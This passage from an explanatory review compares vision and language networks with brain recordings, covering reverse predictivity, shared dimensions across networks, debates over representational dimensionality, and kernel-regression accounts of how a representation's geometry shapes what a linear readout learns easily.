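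Paris and Finn then trained probes to read properties of the words from the brain-predictive directions and from an equal number of PCA directions. With only a few directions, the probes read a word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word better from the brain-predictive directions in all three datasets. They read concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something tangible, better from these directions only in the fMRI data.

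Across all the properties, the profile of advantages was similar for the two sets of electrode recordings (r = 0.70), although the people and stories were different. Neither profile resembled the one from fMRI (r = −0.11 and −0.12). The part of a language model that counts as brain-predictive therefore depends a good deal on the recording method.

In some cases, the loudness of the speech was also easier to read from the brain-predictive directions, even though the networks received only a transcript. These directions must therefore reflect some property of the words that tends to go with loudness. Any other property on the list could also be readable only because it goes with something else, so the profiles don't establish which properties the brain responds to.

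### Predicting the network from the brain

In *Reverse Predictivity* (2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026), Muzellec and Kar used regression to predict activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques from the units of vision networks, and to predict the units from IT activity. Networks that predicted about half of the variance in IT often contained units that the IT recordings could not predict. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against varied backgrounds. Another 300 images showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

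*Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* reports that recordings from IT explained only 12 percent of the variance of the average unit in one network trained with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to respond alike to two altered copies of the same photograph. A change in training could raise this figure. The researchers chose this type of network because its asymmetry is particularly large. They combined the forward score F and the reverse score R into a single number, 2FR/(F + R), which is low whenever either score is low. It is 0.8 for the network with features a, b and c, and about 0.20 for the SimCLR network.

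A low reverse score could mean that the electrodes sampled too few neurons. That study used at most 168 recording sites, and a layer can have thousands of units. Muzellec and Kar therefore also predicted each monkey's IT responses from the other's, and the scores were about the same in both directions. The documentation for their software, *Reverse Predictivity* on PyPI, treats the monkey-to-monkey score as the upper limit for a network.

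This control shows that the method does not produce an asymmetry by itself. It is less informative about how much of IT the electrodes captured, because two similar samples from similar brains would predict each other equally well even if both missed much of IT.

The regression is also linear, which may hide part of a real match. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, trained copies of one vision network that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Even between these copies, linear regression was only moderately accurate in the intermediate layers. The copies' activity was close to linearly related just before each unit's nonlinear step, but that step disrupted the relation. When they undid the step, applied a linear map and then reapplied the step, the predictions improved substantially.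 Forward prediction has the same weakness, but it can draw on thousands of units to compensate.

The reverse score seems to depend little on whether the animal is doing a task. In *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026) recorded from two monkeys while they either just looked at images or had to tell the objects apart. The 38 networks predicted IT better on average when the monkeys were only looking, but the overall reverse scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.577).

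### Common and unique units

Muzellec and Kar call the units that IT predicts well "common" and those it predicts poorly "unique". The SimCLR study used the top and bottom 20 percent of units, while their earlier conference abstract, *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), used the top and bottom 10 percent. The abstract reports recordings from 288 IT sites in two macaques, along with the performance of 80 people, on 45 tasks of telling two objects apart. The best-predicted units matched the performance of both the people and the monkeys more closely than the worst-predicted units (p < 0.05).

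This suggests that the shared units carry much of the information relevant to recognising objects. The same pattern appeared within the monkeys, where the IT neurons best predicted by another monkey's IT were also better at predicting human performance. Widely shared signals may therefore be the useful ones for object recognition in both networks and brains. However, a unit that is "unique" relative to IT could still match neurons in another part of the brain.

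According to Muzellec and Kar, reverse predictivity is influenced by the number of feature dimensions, the training objective, and adversarial robustness, which is resistance to tiny image changes designed to fool a network. A later talk abstract, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, reports that making networks larger or optimising them for a single task raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity. In the a, b, c example, a larger network might raise forward predictivity by coding b more accurately, but lower reverse predictivity by acquiring new features d and e that the brain lacks.

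### Dimensions that many vision networks share

If most of a network's directions have no match in the brain, they may still have one in other networks. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored over 200,000 dimensions, each a principal component of some network layer, on universality and brain similarity. Universality is the average accuracy with which other networks predict a dimension by linear regression. Brain similarity is the average accuracy with which fMRI data from the visual cortex predict it, using eight people who all saw the same 872 images. Brain similarity is therefore a form of reverse predictivity, computed for directions instead of units.

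Chen and Bonner compared 20 networks that differed only in their starting weights, 19 with different architectures, and 9 trained on different tasks. In all three groups, most dimensions scored near zero for similarity both to the other networks and to the fMRI data, and a small number scored high on both. Hardly any dimensions were similar to the brain but missing from the other networks, which suggests that the match with the brain depends little on any particular architecture or task.

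Networks with random weights also shared dimensions with each other, because photographs have statistical regularities that remain after random filtering. Those dimensions were much less similar to the brain than the ones trained networks shared, so learning accounts for a good part of the match. Adjusting the scores for the reliability of the fMRI data didn't change the pattern much.

Chen and Bonner reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. The number of shared dimensions may be larger, because removing low-variance dimensions barely changes similarity scores.

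In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 162 networks and 22,248 images of objects. They described each network by 50 dimensions of its similarity structure and measured how universal each dimension was, meaning how often it recurred in other networks. Networks whose dimensions were more universal predicted macaque IT better (r = 0.74), and within a network the more universal half of the dimensions predicted it better than the other half. The universal dimensions mostly grouped images by meaning, such as animals or food. People could not interpret 78 percent of the least universal ones.

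### A common geometry across people

The Platonic representation hypothesis would explain why networks share dimensions. According to this hypothesis, independently trained networks converge on similar geometries because they all recover the same structure of the world. In the stronger version, the geometries are similar enough to translate between two networks' representations without showing the networks any of the same inputs.

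In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) tested the strong form on fMRI from eight people who had each seen thousands of photographs. They fitted the translation between people only on photographs that no two people had in common. For each person, they learned a compact representation that stayed stable when the same photograph appeared again. They then clustered the points in each person's representation and matched clusters between people by their relative positions. These rough matches gave a first rotation from one person's points to another's, which they improved over many rounds.

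The test used 515 photographs that all eight people had seen and that were left out of the fitting. After the rotation, the correct photograph was the nearest match 78 percent of the time, and its average rank was 2.70, compared with 258 for guessing. Ridge regression fitted on photographs that both people had seen did somewhat better, at 89 percent and an average rank of 1.64. A rotation can't stretch one cloud of points to fit another, so much of the geometry must already have been the same.

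Marcos-Manchón and colleagues also mapped each person's fMRI onto an artificial network's activity space, to compare people in a common space. With the best vision network, this method identified 48 percent of the photographs. Some of what people's visual systems share may therefore be missing from these networks. But the comparison favours the direct method, which was trained to tell individual photographs apart.

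### Why does the shared part look so small?

A few shared directions can produce high similarity scores if the network's other directions have low variance. In a layer with 10 shared directions of variance 1 and 990 network-only directions of variance 0.001, the shared directions are 1 percent of the total but carry 91 percent of the variance. If the brain area codes exactly those ten, with equal strength, forward predictivity is 1 and linear CKA is above 0.999, but a reverse score averaged over all 1,000 directions is 0.01.

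Low-variance directions can't be the whole explanation, however. Units usually mix directions, and if every unit in this imaginary layer mixed them evenly, brain activity would predict about 91 percent of each unit's variance. In the SimCLR network, the figure was 12 percent. Mahner and colleagues also found that network-specific dimensions contributed about as much to a network's similarity structure as universal ones. In language models, some directions that don't help predict brain activity must have high variance, because PCA needed hundreds of directions to match what reduced-rank regression did with tens.

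Some directions in a network may seem to be missing from the brain only because the network was compared with the wrong brain area. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, separated the activity of vision networks into one subspace for a picture's content and another for its style, such as texture and colours. The content subspace better predicted activity in higher visual cortex, and the style subspace better predicted activity in lower visual cortex. A researcher who looked only at IT could easily mistake the style directions for directions found only in the network.

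Another explanation for the low rank is that brain recordings are too noisy and coarse to reveal more shared directions. Suppose a brain and a network share 1,000 directions, the brain's variance along the nth direction is 1/n, and the recording adds noise with a variance of 0.05 along each one. Beyond the twentieth direction the noise is stronger than the signal, so a regression with limited data would find only about twenty of the 1,000.

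The untrained GPT-2 has an equally low rank, which favours this explanation. The feature profiles from electrodes and from fMRI don't match, which gives it some further support by suggesting that each kind of recording captures only part of what a network and a brain share.

However, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) found structure in fMRI responses to natural scenes across four orders of magnitude of dimensions. fMRI can evidently detect far more than tens of directions, at least in visual cortex.

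Paris and Finn leave the question open for language and suggest that the networks may also lack part of what the brain represents. Playing the same story to the same people many more times would help to show whether noise or this gap in the networks limits the rank. As averaging removes the noise, the rank should rise if noise set the limit and stay near 20 if the networks lack the rest.

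## Do brain-like representations have few dimensions or many?

Two papers seem to give opposite answers. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, found that within a language network, the layers that best predict brain activity tend to have the highest intrinsic dimension. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization*, found that among vision networks, those that best predict brain activity tend to have the lowest.

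Earlier work also suggested that brain-like representations have many dimensions. Elmoznino and Bonner reported in 2024 that vision networks predict activity in visual cortex better when their representations of natural images have a higher effective dimension. However, Conwell and colleagues found that effective dimension alone may not reliably indicate how well a network predicts activity in high-level visual cortex.

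Much of the disagreement arises because studies use "dimensionality" to mean several different quantities, and because some compare layers while others compare whole networks. Some disagreement remains after accounting for both.

### How one representation can have both

Linear and nonlinear counts of dimensions can disagree in real recordings too. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, gives the example of grid cells, neurons that track a rat's position as it moves. The activity of hundreds of these cells stays mostly within six linear dimensions. Within those six, it lies on a doughnut-shaped surface, where two coordinates locate any point.

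The gap can be much larger. Suppose the camera circles the cup again, with θ as its angle, and a layer has 100 units with activities cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 50θ and sin 50θ. Over the full circle, all the units have the same variance and no two are correlated, so the effective dimension is exactly 100. But the intrinsic dimension is still 1, because the points form a single closed curve.

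The estimated intrinsic dimension also depends on how densely the photographs sample the curve. If they are a tenth of a degree apart, each point's nearest neighbours lie along the curve, and the estimate will be close to 1. If they are ten degrees apart, the distance between any two points is from 9.7 to 10.3. Points scattered through many dimensions are also nearly equidistant, so the estimate will be high.

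### The power law in visual cortex

Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons in mouse primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of visual processing, while showing the mice image sets that included 2,800 photographs. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) summarizes their finding that the eigenspectrum of the responses to natural images followed a power law with a spectral exponent α close to 1.

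The exponent makes a large difference to how the variance is spread. For a power law over 1,000 directions, the figures are:

| Exponent α | Variance outside the ten strongest directions | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92 percent | 510 |
| 1 | 61 percent | 34 |
| 2 | 6 percent | 2.5 |

A fast decay leaves little variance for detail. *Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) explains that the exponent α reflects how variance is split between coarse distinctions, such as animate versus inanimate, and fine ones, such as one face versus another. With α = 2, the fine distinctions have so little variance that noise can easily hide them.

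A slow decay has a different cost, which the camera example can show. Turning the camera by a tiny angle changes cos nθ and sin nθ by an amount proportional to n, so the finer patterns change faster. With all 50 pairs equally strong, the point moves about 29 times as far as it would on a plain circle with the same total variance. If the nth pair instead has a variance of n to the power −α, the squared distance moved is proportional to

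Σ n² · n^(−α) = Σ n^(2−α)

As the number of pairs grows, this sum stays finite only if α is greater than 3. Otherwise, there is no limit to how fast the response can change with a tiny turn, so the code is not smooth. Two nearly identical photographs could produce very different activity.

Natural photographs differ in many ways, not just in one angle. With d independent features there are many more patterns at each level of fineness, so the nth pattern is less fine, and its rate of change grows as n^(1/d) instead of n. The sum becomes Σ n^(2/d − α), which is finite only if

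α > 1 + 2/d

Stringer and colleagues proved this limit for very large populations of neurons. The limit is 3 for stimuli that vary along one feature, 1.2 for ten features, and close to 1 for stimuli as varied as natural images. Mouse V1 would therefore spread its variance about as widely as a smooth code allows. Stringer and colleagues conjectured that this balances detail against robustness, though their theorem doesn't show that this balance is useful.

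Later analyses disagree about how widely the variance is spread. *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025) found that two exponents describe the decay of variance in mouse V1 better than one, with variance falling faster in the later directions. That would make the representation substantially lower-dimensional and still smooth, but no longer at the limit of smoothness.

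*Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reanalysed the data from Stringer and colleagues with a nonlinear estimator. It found an intrinsic dimension of about 150, similar to the effective dimension, so the high linear estimate was not the result of a low-dimensional surface being curved. With a random subset of 32 images, the estimated intrinsic dimension fell to about 15.

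Gauthaman and colleagues found a power law in fMRI responses from human visual cortex. They argue that the number of dimensions there is not well defined, because any estimate would depend on the size of the dataset. With an exponent of α = 1, the effective dimension is 34 over 1,000 directions but 58 over 10,000. Their fitted exponent was about 1.6, but it can't be compared directly with the exponent from mice because the estimation methods differ. According to *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025), no earlier estimator of this effective dimension handled both noise and small samples.

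### Networks above and below the brain's exponent

In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found an exponent close to 1 in macaque V1 as well. They had data from only 166 neurons and called for larger recordings to confirm the result.

They then measured two vision networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, each in an ordinary version and in a version trained to resist adversarial image changes. All the exponents were well below 1, so the networks spread their variance over more directions than V1 does. The robust versions had slightly higher exponents, and so fewer dimensions, and they predicted V1 better.

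Kong and colleagues traced part of the difference to how the networks respond to fine detail. When they showed the networks striped patterns, many units responded most to the narrowest stripes, which few macaque V1 cells prefer. The robust networks had fewer such units, but still more than V1 does.

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) found the opposite relation in digital twins of mouse V1, which are networks trained to predict the responses of recorded neurons. Architectures that predicted the neurons better had lower exponents (r = −0.81), meaning more dimensions. The networks' hidden layers had higher exponents than those reported for mouse V1, so their variance was concentrated in fewer directions than in V1 itself.

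These two findings agree if a good match depends on having an exponent close to the brain's, since the vision networks' exponents were below it and the digital twins' were above it. Neither comparison shows that the exponent caused the better predictions. Making a network robust changes much more than its eigenspectrum, and Kong and colleagues compared only two pairs of networks in this part of their study. A causal test would have to set the exponent during training.

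### Why the middle layers of language networks predict the brain best

Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello studied the layers within each of six language networks, which had 125 million to 13 billion weights, and three speech networks. The brain data were fMRI recordings from three people who each heard about 20 hours of stories, and the same Podcast ECoG recordings that Paris and Finn used.

They fitted an encoding model to each layer and separately estimated the layer's intrinsic dimension. For the language networks, they used 10,000 random 20-word passages from a general collection of text instead of the stories from the brain experiments, so that the estimate would describe what the layer does with language in general.

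GRIDE estimates the dimension of a set of points by comparing each point's distance to its kth nearest neighbour with its distance to its 2kth. In d dimensions, the second distance is about 2^(1/d) times the first, so the ratio is about 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions. GRIDE finds the dimension that best fits the ratios across all the points.

In most of the networks, a layer's intrinsic dimension and how well it predicted brain activity rose and fell together, peaking at similar depths. In OPT-1.3b, a language network with 24 layers, intrinsic dimension and ECoG prediction both peaked at layer 15, and fMRI prediction peaked at layer 17. Across the layers of all nine networks, the rank correlation between dimension and prediction was 0.72 for fMRI and 0.43 for ECoG. Individually, five of the six language networks had fMRI correlations between 0.82 and 0.94.

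The clearest exception was WavLM-base-plus, a speech network, with a correlation of −0.14 for fMRI. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the network's match with auditory cortex, which depends on low-level properties of the sound. Voxels near the primary auditory cortex also departed from the pattern when a language network predicted their activity.

A language network gets better at predicting the next word all the way to its last layer, but its match with the brain peaks 40 to 70 percent of the way through. This counts against the common explanation that brains and language networks are similar because both predict upcoming words. Cheng and colleagues put intrinsic dimension and next-word prediction into one statistical model of how well the networks predicted fMRI activity. An increase of one standard deviation in intrinsic dimension went with an increase of 0.63 standard deviations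 in the fMRI score, while next-word prediction added almost nothing. For ECoG both factors mattered, but the effect of dimension was about four times as large.

They explain this by proposing that a network first builds a rich description of the text's meaning and then narrows it down to a choice of next word. Probes supported this explanation, since they could most easily read higher-order properties, such as whether two clauses had swapped places, near the peak in dimension. Dimension and brain prediction also grew together over successive versions of the language network Pythia-6.9b during training, with a correlation of 0.96 for fMRI and 0.64 for ECoG.

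### Does a higher dimension cause the match?

Cheng and colleagues went beyond correlation by brain-tuning WavLM-base-plus, training it further so that its ninth layer predicted fMRI responses to speech. They tuned a separate copy for each of the three people. Brain prediction improved, word meanings became easier to read from the layer, and the layer's intrinsic dimension rose. This shows that training for a closer match can raise the dimension, but not that the higher dimension contributed to the other two changes.

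A control experiment suggests that better brain prediction doesn't require an increase in intrinsic dimension. They trained the same layer to reproduce the activity of Llama-3-8B, a language network, for the same input. Brain prediction and semantic content improved again, but intrinsic dimension did not increase. This result seems to conflict with their conclusion that high intrinsic dimension is necessary, though not sufficient, for good brain prediction.

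In another control, Cheng and colleagues raised the dimension without any learning. They gave each word a random list of numbers and passed it through random weights and sine functions, producing between 128 and 2,048 features that were built without any information about the structure of language. Adding more features raised both the intrinsic dimension and the accuracy of brain prediction, but for fMRI the accuracy levelled off near R = 0.04, where R is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. The best layers of trained networks exceeded R = 0.1 with a lower intrinsic dimension. Cheng and colleagues conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features, some of which happen to be useful for predicting brain responses.

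Using a nonlinear measure mattered for some networks. In one person's fMRI data, effective dimension tracked brain prediction in the three OPT networks, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.94. In Pythia-6.9b the correlation was −0.05, because effective dimension generally kept rising in the later layers while brain prediction fell.

### Lower local dimension in vision networks

Yu and colleagues compared different networks rather than layers within a single network. Most of their analysis used ConvNeXt, a family of vision networks with similar designs but different sizes and training data. They predicted fMRI responses to natural scenes, focusing mainly on a part of visual cortex that responds strongly to images of bodies. They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each point and its K nearest neighbours.

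With K = 100, networks with a lower dimension predicted brain activity better, were more similar to the most accurate network and recognised objects more accurately. These relationships were weaker but still significant across 51 networks from four families.

The correlations weakened as the neighbourhood grew, and at large scales they sometimes changed sign. To test whether sample size explained this, Yu and colleagues compared a photograph's 1,000 nearest neighbours with 1,000 photographs chosen at random. The correlations were stable among the neighbours but weaker and less consistent in the random sample.

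A cloud of points can have a low local dimension and still spread in many directions overall. For example, the points for photographs of dogs might differ from one another in only a few ways, while the many groups of objects together spread across hundreds of directions. The findings of Yu and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Elmoznino and Bonner.

They are harder to reconcile with *Geometric properties of object manifolds in neural network models of visual cortex* (Bonner, Elmoznino and Conwell, 2024), which compared 492 networks. The networks that best predicted visual cortex kept object categories well separated, but the points within each category formed high-dimensional clouds. A photograph's nearest neighbours often show the same kind of object, which might suggest that these clouds should be low-dimensional too. Both findings could still hold if the clouds are strongly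 curved, like the loop of cup photographs.

Network size and training data could also explain Yu and colleagues' result. Larger networks and networks trained on more photographs had lower local dimensions, predicted brain activity better and were more accurate, so low dimension may simply be a marker of better training. Yu and colleagues also reduced each network to its 300 strongest directions before predicting brain activity. This removes more of the variance from networks whose variance is widely spread, and may have put them at a disadvantage. The appendix describes the correlation in individual people as positive, which contradicts the main text.

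### What the estimates of intrinsic dimension measure

Both sets of findings have a more basic problem. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that in almost all standard networks, the true intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer to the next. This is because each layer can stretch the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. A layer can crumple a two-dimensional sheet, but can't turn it into a three-dimensional solid.

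Yet the estimated dimension usually rises in the early layers, including in the three language networks that Schulte and Rügamer measured with GRIDE. They conclude that the common estimators do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. In simulations, the estimates fell further below the true dimension as it increased.

The camera example suggests how this can happen. A layer that crumples the curve by turning cos θ and sin θ into all 100 activities leaves its intrinsic dimension at 1. But if the photographs are far apart, the distances between their new activities are nearly equal, and the estimated intrinsic dimension goes up.

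The correlations with brain prediction remain, but they need a different interpretation. Cheng and colleagues' peak in the middle layers shows that the distances to near and slightly farther neighbours became more alike there. Yu and colleagues' low values show that a photograph's closest neighbours were much closer to it than its hundredth-closest. This could mean that similar images form tight clusters, which would also help a network recognise objects.

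### Comparing like with like

The main comparisons differ in what they vary and what they measure:

| What varies | Measure | A better match goes with |
|---|---|---|
| Vision networks (Elmoznino and Bonner) | Effective dimension | More dimensions |
| Vision networks (Yu and colleagues) | Local intrinsic dimension | Fewer dimensions |
| Layers of language and speech networks (Cheng and colleagues) | Intrinsic dimension | More dimensions |
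| Ordinary and robust vision networks (Kong and colleagues) | Spectral exponent | Fewer dimensions |
| Digital twins of mouse V1 (*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*) | Spectral exponent | More dimensions |

The relation between the number of dimensions and the brain score across layers can even reverse across networks. Suppose network A has 40 dimensions and a brain score of 0.3 in its middle layer, and 20 dimensions and a score of 0.2 in its last. Network B has 30 dimensions and a score of 0.4 in its middle layer, and 12 dimensions and a score of 0.3 in its last. Within each network, the layer with more dimensions has the higher score, but at either depth, the network with fewer dimensions does. Measuring every layer of the same set of networks on the same stimuli would show whether this reversal explains the difference between the findings for language and vision.

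Dimensionality also differs between brain areas. *Dimensionality Mismatch Between Brains and Artificial Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025) compared vision networks with fMRI from people viewing natural images. Linear and nonlinear dimension both rose along the human ventral visual stream, the pathway that recognises objects. Linear dimension also rose through most of the networks, though only when the analysis pooled each feature over the image. But nonlinear dimension collapsed in the networks' late layers.

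The paper suggests that late layers compress their input too much and may generalise less flexibly than the brain. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, link a low local dimension to better object recognition. Compression could help a network on the task it was trained for and still remove information that other tasks need. Neither study tests this directly, and the estimates of nonlinear dimension have the problems that Schulte and Rügamer identified.

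Ghosh and colleagues found evidence that dimensionality depends on the task. In human fMRI data, most ventral visual areas had an eigenspectrum close to a power law with α near 1, but several higher areas did not. The effective rank, another linear measure of dimensionality, rose along the hierarchy (ρ = 0.69). The higher areas therefore seemed to use many directions, but a limited set. Weak fMRI signals in some of these areas could also have worsened the fit.

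They saw a similar change in a ResNet-18 network. After training without labels, its eigenspectrum followed a power law. Further training to recognise objects improved its accuracy, but the eigenspectrum no longer fitted a power law well. Even within one network, the best spread of variance may depend on whether the representation is used for many purposes or one.

### How the dimensions are arranged

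The number of dimensions doesn't show which information each direction carries. Suppose that changing an object's identity moves its point in one direction and turning the object moves it in another. If the directions are at right angles, a readout can identify the object whichever way it faces. If they nearly coincide, turning a cup may move its point in much the same way as replacing it with a bowl. The representation has two dimensions in both cases, but identity is much easier to read in the first.

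Keeping different kinds of information in separate directions is called factorisation. To measure it for pose, researchers change only the pose and calculate how much of the resulting variance lies outside the subspace in which other properties vary. Factorisation keeps the pose available for tasks such as picking up a cup, whereas an invariant representation loses it because its activity hardly changes when the object turns.

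In monkeys, object identity becomes more factorised from other information between V4, an intermediate visual area, and inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This factorisation matters for recognition. Rotating the average responses to different objects, so that they differ along the directions in which responses to a single object vary, makes the objects much harder to tell apart, even though the amount of variance within and between objects stays the same.

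Vision networks that factorise more also tend to match the brain better, across 12 sets of neural, fMRI and behavioural data from monkeys and humans. Invariance is less consistently related to the match. Networks that ignore changes in background and lighting tend to match better, but networks that ignore changes in pose or camera viewpoint do not. Factorisation also helps predict which networks match best after accounting for their object-recognition accuracy.

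This may help explain why a high effective dimension often goes with a good match to brain activity. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are likely to be nearly at right angles, which leaves more room to keep different kinds of information apart. Extra dimensions make this factorisation easier but don't guarantee it. They don't guarantee good brain prediction either, as the random features in the language experiment show.

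## Why does the geometry of a representation act as an inductive bias?

Two representations can carry the same information and still make different tasks easy to learn. The theory that explains this starts with a simple learner, a linear readout, which computes a weighted sum of the activity of a layer's units. Learning changes only the weights and leaves the layer's activity fixed.

### Strong directions need fewer examples

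Take system B from the example of the discs. Its size unit responds +1 or −1, and its colour unit only +0.1 or −0.1, so the variance is 1 along the size direction and 0.01 along the colour direction. Suppose a readout learns from ten labelled discs, and the labels contain noise with a variance of 1. For a single unit with activity a and a label y, ridge regression gives a weight of Σay / (Σa² + κ), where the sums run over the examples and κ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With P examples along a direction of variance λ, Σa² is about Pλ, and the noise in the labels averages out over many sets of examples. On average, the readout therefore recovers this fraction of the correct weight:

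Pλ / (Pλ + κ)

The best penalty equals the noise variance if the weights that tasks require are typically about 1. With that penalty, the readout recovers 91 percent (10/11) of the size signal but only 9 percent (0.1/1.1) of the colour signal. It would need 1,000 examples to learn colour as well as it learns size from ten.

The difference comes from the same preference for small weights that lowers B's ridge regression score as a predictor of A. With more examples than units, removing the penalty would remove the preference. But a real layer usually has more units than there are examples, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the examples exactly. Gradient descent from zero weights reaches the set with the smallest norm, so strong directions keep their advantage even without an explicit penalty.

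### How similarity guides generalisation

*Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression* (Dorrell and Latham, 2026) explains the same bias in terms of similarity. For example, if a readout is trained on a single example, a large red disc with the label +1, and uses the smallest weights that fit that example, its output for any other disc is that disc's similarity (dot product) to the large red disc, divided by the large red disc's similarity to itself.

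| New disc | Output from A | Output from B |
|---|---|---|
| Large blue | 0 | 0.98 |
| Small red | 0 | −0.98 |
| Small blue | −1 | −1 |

Both readouts fit the example perfectly. But B's readout gives almost the same output for the large blue disc as for the large red one, so it has generalised by size, much as the child in the fruit example might generalise by shape. A's readout relies equally on size and colour.

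The kernel is the function that gives the similarity of any two stimuli. Kernel regression passes the stimuli through a fixed step, which may be nonlinear, and then fits a linear readout. The fixed step could be a trained network with frozen weights or a brain area. The kernel contains the same similarities that CKA compares, so a measure of geometry also indirectly measures what a readout can easily learn.

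Dorrell and Latham apply this to the fly's smell circuit, where signals from about 50 types of input spread to some 2,000 cells. The wiring is not quite random. They show that a readout learns a task more easily when the task depends on inputs with extra connections, or on groups of inputs that tend to connect to the same cells. Since this wiring develops without neural activity, evolution may have built in a bias towards certain smells.

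### The learning curve

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, derived a formula for the average error of such a readout after P examples. It uses the principal directions of the representation. The activity along each direction forms a pattern across the stimuli, and any task that the representation supports is a weighted sum of these patterns. If vₖ is the weight of the kth pattern and λₖ the variance along its direction, the expected squared error is approximately

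E = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ vₖ² · (κ / (λₖP + κ))²

The fraction κ/(λₖP + κ) is the part of the kth pattern that the readout has not learned, which is one minus the recovered fraction in the disc example. The factor in front, where γ = P Σ λₖ²/(λₖP + κ)², accounts for chance differences between sets of examples.

The effective penalty κ now has to satisfy its own equation:

κ = δ + κ Σ λₖ/(λₖP + κ)

Here δ is the explicit ridge penalty. The second term comes from the directions that the readout hasn't learned yet, which affect the fit much as noise would. As P grows, κ falls towards δ.

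The error therefore depends on two properties of the representation. One is how quickly the variances fall, which determines how strongly the readout favours the leading patterns. The other is whether the task consists mainly of those patterns, which is known as task–code alignment. Bordelon and Pehlevan measure it by the share of the task that the top k patterns contain:

C(k) = (v₁² + … + vₖ²) / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

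The readout would eventually learn the task either way, but it needs only a few examples if C(k) rises quickly and many if C(k) rises slowly.

### A bias towards some tasks costs others

No representation can make every task easy. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) proves this using learnability, which is the average fraction of each pattern above that the readout recovers. The learnabilities of a complete set of independent patterns add up to at most the number of training examples, and to exactly that number when there is no ridge penalty. Raising the variance along one direction makes its pattern easier to learn and can only make the others harder.

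Imagine three representations with 100 directions each. In one, all the variances are equal, and in the other two, they follow power laws with exponents of 1 and 2. With ten examples and no ridge penalty, the theory predicts that a readout recovers these shares:

| Pattern | Equal variances | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10 percent | 75 percent | 98 percent |
| 10th | 10 percent | 23 percent | 33 percent |
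| 100th | 10 percent | 3 percent | 0.5 percent |

In each column, the shares of all 100 patterns add up to the equivalent of ten fully learned patterns. With equal variances, the readout learns only a tenth of each pattern. With an exponent of 2, it learns almost all of the leading pattern and almost none of the last.

A brain-derived constraint that makes some tasks easier for a readout must therefore make others harder. This may matter little in practice, because most possible tasks are arbitrary ways of labelling stimuli that nobody needs to learn. But the constraint helps only if the brain's geometry favours the tasks of interest, and there is no general reason to expect this for, say, reading X-rays or playing chess.

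### What mouse visual cortex makes easy

Bordelon and Pehlevan applied the theory to published recordings of about 20,000 neurons in mouse V1 responding to striped patterns at many angles. Activity along the strongest directions changed slowly with the angle of the stripes, and activity along weaker directions changed faster.

They then trained readouts on two artificial tasks. In the easier task, the correct label changed only a few times as the stripes rotated, and in the harder one it changed often. The readout made fewer errors on the easier task at every number of examples, and the formula predicted both learning curves closely. The stimuli for the easier task formed two separate groups along the top two directions, but even the top four directions were not enough to separate the stimuli for the harder task.

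A readout from mouse V1 needed fewer examples to reconstruct the coarse structure of a natural photograph than its fine detail. But when the task was to tell pictures of birds from pictures of mice, C(k) rose in nearly a straight line, so the task was spread about evenly over strong and weak directions. Matching a network to mouse V1 would therefore give a readout little help with that task.

A simulation of V1 shows how ignoring a feature can help or hurt learning. Some V1 cells, called complex cells, respond to stripes at a certain angle wherever the light and dark bands fall. The responses of simple cells also depend on the position of the bands. A population of only complex cells learned fastest when the task depended only on the angle, but could not learn a task that depended only on the position of the bands. For a task that needed both, the best mixture of the two cell types changed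 with the number of examples.

The number of examples also affects how much the weak directions matter. In another simulation, cells that each responded to a narrow range of angles gave the worst results with about ten examples and the best with very many. The far end of the eigenspectrum, which largely determines the smoothness limit on the exponent α, therefore has little effect on learning from a few examples.

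Individual neurons also play no role in the theory. When Bordelon and Pehlevan rotated the V1 activity, mixing all the neurons together, the kernel stayed the same and readouts learned equally well. But the rotated versions would have required more spikes, so saving energy may be one reason brains have privileged axes.

For these results, Bordelon and Pehlevan grouped the stripes by angle into 100 ranges and averaged about 45 responses in each. But a readout in a living brain would have to learn from single noisy responses, and they show that such noise can cause errors that remain no matter how many examples the readout learns from.

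### Why some networks predict neurons well

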